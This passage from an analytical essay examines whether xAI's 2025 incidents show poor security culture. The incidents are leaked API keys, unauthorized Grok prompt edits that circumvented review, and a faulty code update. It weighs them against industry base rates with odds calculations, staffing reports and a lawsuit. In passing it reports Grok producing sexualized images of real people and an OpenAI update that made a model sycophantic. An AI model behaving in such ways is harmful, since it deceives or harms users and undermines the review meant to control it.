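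The closest parallel is a leak at a company that did not let Wiz name it. A deleted fork of the company's code contained a token for Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share models. The token gave access to about 1,000 private models, compared with at least 60 for the first xAI key. Because Hugging Face stores model files, the token may also have let a stranger download weights, which neither xAI key could do. Employees' keys also exposed the training data for many of the company's private models. The leak attracted far less attention than xAI's because the company remains anonymous.

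Accidental exposure does not seem to be unique to xAI. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, left a database of chat records and secret keys open to anyone on the internet. That summer, search engines indexed ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and OpenAI withdrew the option that had made them searchable. Links to shared chats with Meta's Muse assistant became discoverable in 2026. None of these cases involved an employee's API key.

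Companies can avoid leaks, however. The largest company without a leak in Wiz's study had 60 public repositories and 28 members in its GitHub organization. Wiz thought good secrets management was a more likely explanation than luck.

### How much one leak should change the odds

The base rate limits how much anyone can learn from a single leak. Suppose a reader thinks, before hearing of any incident, that one in five leading AI companies has clearly worse security than its peers. The odds that xAI is one of them are then 1 to 4, or 0.25. News of a leak changes the odds like this:

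new odds = old odds × (share of worse companies that leak ÷ share of other companies that leak)

Even if every company with worse security than its peers leaked keys, and 65% of the other companies did too, a leak would multiply the odds that xAI's security is worse than its peers' by only 1 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.5. The odds would rise from 0.25 to at most 0.38, which is an increase in probability from 20% to 28%.

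This limit is correct only if 65% is the rate among companies that are *not* worse than their peers, but Wiz's figure covers both groups. If a fifth of the companies are worse and all of them have leaked, the rate among the rest must be about 56%. The largest possible factor is then 1.8, and the probability rises to 31%. If "worse" instead means the worse half of the industry, the rate among the better half could be as low as 30%, which would allow a factor of 3.3. A leak would then raise the probability from 50% to 77%.

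Slow revocation is separate evidence. GitGuardian retests old leaks, and of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% in January 2026. The share still working after two months must have been at least as high, because revoked keys normally stay revoked. On these figures, leaving a key active for 60 days multiplies the odds by at most 1 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.4.

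But GitGuardian's sample comes from all of public GitHub, including students and abandoned projects. A company with billions of dollars should revoke a leaked key to its private models much faster. If only 20% of comparable companies would have left such a key working for two months, the factor could be as high as 5. Nobody seems to have published that rate, so the slow revocation could be anywhere from barely stronger to much stronger evidence than the leak itself.

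| Evidence | Rate assumed for companies no worse than their peers | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| One leak | 65%, from Wiz | 1.5 |
| Key still working after two months | 70%, from GitGuardian's sample of all GitHub | 1.4 |
| The same, among AI companies only | 20%, invented | 5 |
| A second leak after a first | 90%, invented | 1.1 |

The second leak is probably weaker evidence than the first. Wiz's 65% is the share of companies with at least one leak. The chance that a company which has leaked once will leak again is probably much higher, because the conditions behind the first leak often persist. If 90% of ordinary companies with one leak go on to have another, the second leak adds a factor of only 1.1, and the two leaks and one slow revocation together raise the probability from 20% to 38%. Using the same factor for both leaks would give 1.54 × 1.54 × 1.43, or about 3.4, and raise the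 probability to 46%.

Slow revocation and leaks can also share a cause. In March 2025 GitHub did not recognize xAI's keys, so it could not stop the employee from publishing one or send an alert about it. That gap helped cause the leak and prolong it, so counting it twice would exaggerate the case against xAI. GitGuardian's figure partly avoids this problem because every secret in its sample had already leaked, but that sample comes from the wrong population.

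The calculation should also include evidence in xAI's favor. Almost half of Wiz's reports to companies either failed to reach them or got no response, whereas xAI answered GitGuardian in 12 hours and shut off the key soon afterwards. Suppose, again using invented figures, that 55% of ordinary companies and 40% of worse ones answer such a report. xAI's answer would then multiply the odds by 0.73 and lower the probability from 38% to about 31%.

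The calculation shows that two leaked keys are fairly weak evidence that xAI's security was worse than its competitors', because most leading companies in the industry have leaked something. The percentages don't estimate how bad xAI's security is. Caturegli may still be right that xAI's practices were poor, since an entire industry can have poor practices.

### The prompt changes are different evidence

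There is no study like Wiz's for prompt edits. AI companies rarely announce that an employee has changed a live prompt without permission, and outsiders usually can't tell, so nobody knows how many other companies have had incidents like xAI's in February and May. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 went through its normal approval process, and no other large developer seems to have blamed employees for two unauthorized prompt edits within three months. This comparison counts only modestly against xAI, because few developers publish their prompts or run a chatbot that replies in public.

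xAI's own statements are more useful than the comparison. A leaked key doesn't show whether xAI had sensible rules that one person broke. In May, by contrast, xAI said that somebody had circumvented its review process, which means that the process did not stop a determined or careless person. In February Babuschkin said that an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone. Neither conclusion depends on how other companies behave.

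The July code update also showed failures in testing and monitoring. The three incidents are good evidence that xAI had weak control over Grok's instructions in the first half of 2025. The evidence that xAI had weaker control than other developers is not as good, and all of it concerns one product.

### Safety staff and security staff

Much of the evidence about xAI's priorities concerns content safety, which means keeping a model from producing harmful answers. Information security means protecting keys, data and weights, and deciding who can change a system. Different teams usually handle the two, and a company can be strong in one and weak in the other.

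The best-known staffing figure for xAI is for its AI safety team. Citing two unnamed people, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* that the team had just two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with Grok, so its size gives almost no indication of how many people managed xAI's credentials. No reliable figure for xAI's information-security staff seems to be public.

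Small safety teams are relevant to the prompt incidents because someone has to test how a new instruction changes Grok's answers. Three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behavior announced their departures in early December 2025. After Grok produced many sexualized images of real people that winter, xAI advertised new safety jobs. The jobs covered problems such as abuse, spam and child safety, not access to internal systems.

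Siddiqui and colleagues report that safety teams at X, by then part of the same company, had trouble working out which xAI team to contact with concerns. GitGuardian had the same difficulty from outside. Unclear responsibility slows the response to a leaked key as well as to a harmful image.

The 2026 departures are easier to verify but harder to connect with the incidents. Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, announced in February that he was leaving (Fortune, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* that nine of the 11 co-founders other than Musk had left since 2024, four of them in February and March 2026, and that about a dozen senior engineers had also left. Departures in 2026 can't have caused the incidents of 2025, but they could have made repairs harder, because experienced engineers often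 know which old program still uses a key or why a forgotten block of instructions is still in the code.

That March, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". He compared the process to an earlier one at Tesla and did not mention keys, prompts or access. He may have been referring to security, but he could as easily have meant the company's products, its organization or its difficulty in catching up with rivals.

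Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) describes a letter from SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds. The group complained that SpaceX's share prospectus mentioned neither the co-founders' exit nor Musk's post about rebuilding. It questioned whether SpaceX should have reconsidered the value of xAI's assets, not whether those assets were secure. SOC owns no SpaceX shares and had criticized the company before. The omissions make the prospectus an incomplete guide to xAI's condition, although SpaceX listed staff turnover there as a general risk.

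### The Devin Kim lawsuit

In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former engineer on the team that refined Grok after its initial training, sued xAI in a California state court. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), he claims that he complained repeatedly to his supervisors that xAI gave safety low priority. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety findings to its leadership. Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

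Mullick (2026) reports in *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* that Kim had warned about discriminatory behavior and about Grok spreading information related to weapons of mass destruction. The complaint mainly blames Ba, not Musk. It accuses Ba of putting rapid development ahead of safeguards and retaliating against employees who objected. xAI and SpaceX had not publicly responded when Mullick wrote.

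These are allegations, and Kim is seeking damages. If a court accepted them, they would be important evidence about xAI's testing, since managers who resist safety work are less likely to fund hostile tests of a prompt or delay a release over a bad result. Kim worked at xAI when the July update went out, so the case could produce internal documents about how the company tested Grok. Nothing in the published accounts of his complaint concerns leaked keys or unauthorized access.

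### Speed, leadership or ordinary error?

Ordinary error best explains how the keys became public. Both men put a credential into a repository, as millions of other programmers did that year, and neither seems to have had a motive to do so. Theories about xAI's leadership add little to this explanation.

Speed better explains why the controls were missing. xAI opened its API in October 2024, but GitHub did not announce that it could detect the company's keys until May 2025. GitGuardian calls such a delay inevitable for new AI providers and cites DeepSeek, for which it found 113,000 leaked keys in 2025. Wiz urges AI companies to arrange detection for their own keys, because many leak them while using their own products. xAI's gap of about seven months was therefore fairly normal for a young company.

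Employees were also under pressure. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that work at xAI regularly ran into nights and weekends in 2025, and that some staff were advised not to take vacations in late spring or early summer. Tired people make more mistakes and have less patience for a review that delays a release. Fatigue may have contributed to the July update, but there is no evidence about the hours worked by the engineers who wrote it.

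xAI had enough money to hire more security engineers. It and X together spent about $5 billion on research and development in 2025, and ten security engineers at an assumed cost of $500,000 each would have added about 0.1%. Finding them may have been harder, since SpaceX told investors that a tight labor market had hurt its recruitment of engineers, particularly for AI. But xAI could have limited the scope of its internal keys without hiring anyone.

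Leadership is therefore responsible for some of what looks like the effect of speed, because managers decide how much checking a fast-moving company does. One former employee said in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* that the company made many decisions about what to release in a company-wide group chat that included Musk. Such a chat is quick and lets many people see a decision, but it is a poor substitute for formal review, because silence can pass for approval and few employees will want to contradict the owner in front of the whole company.

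Leadership is also the most natural explanation for why both unauthorized prompt edits suited Musk. Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, told Siddiqui and colleagues that he often showed her messages in which he asked xAI engineers to make Grok more "based", a slang term of approval for defying liberal opinion. She was in a custody dispute with him and had been the subject of sexualized images made with Grok, so she is not a neutral witness. Her account doesn't show that he asked for either edit, but it fits a workplace where engineers knew what kind of change he would like and where his requests might not go through a formal process.

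Ordinary error probably explains the leaks, haste explains why xAI lacked the controls to limit them, and leadership explains much of what happened to the prompts. These separate causes fit the incidents better than the simpler theory of a broken security culture. That theory gets some support from the problems that continued in 2026, after xAI had had plenty of time to learn from the first ones. However, the uploads by Grok Build's command-line tool and the open apps were mainly failures of product design, and neither involved a leaked xAI key or an unauthorized prompt change.

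### What the record does not test

None of the 2025 incidents exposed Grok's weights, so there is almost no direct evidence for the fourth premise, that the same weakness extends to xAI's most valuable assets.

The leaked API keys could still point to weak security elsewhere at xAI. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the private company repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones, because developers tend to be less careful where they think outsiders can't look. Someone who got into xAI's private code might therefore find keys to more important systems. But that risk exists at any company, and xAI may protect its model weights much better than its API keys. That would be reasonable, since many employees need to query a model and very few need to copy one.

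xAI's written commitments are mostly about theft of the model. In its risk management framework of August 2025, the company stated that its security was good enough to keep a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information. This leaves out governments, which are the most capable thieves. It also does not settle the problem of insiders, because the people behind the February edit and the first leaked key already had access and did not need to steal it.

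California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. xAI has also signed the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for safeguards against insider threats. Both are more relevant to model theft than to a political line in @grok's prompt, and a company could comply with both while still letting one engineer change that prompt.

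In its prospectus, SpaceX is more candid about what could go wrong but promises less. It tells investors that human error, insiders or outside attackers could cause a breach, and that developing AI creates a risk that someone could compromise source code or model weights. It gives no assurance that its security policies will work. Companies write such passages largely to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not an admission of weak security or a commitment to improve it.

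The prospectus also helps explain why internal rules might not restrain Musk. It says he will be able to control the election of SpaceX's directors, and that the company intends to use exemptions from some of the stock exchange's governance requirements. A board committee could still review changes to Grok, but its members would depend on Musk for their seats.

Outside assessment would be more persuasive than any of these documents, but very little of it is public. The National Security Agency's review of Grok is classified. SpaceX says that, as a government contractor, it is subject to the Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which requires companies to meet a security standard to win new contracts. The standard depends on the level of scrutiny a contract requires. The program covers systems that handle government contract information, so a good result would not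 necessarily apply to the servers that run @grok or the keys that xAI issues to its researchers.
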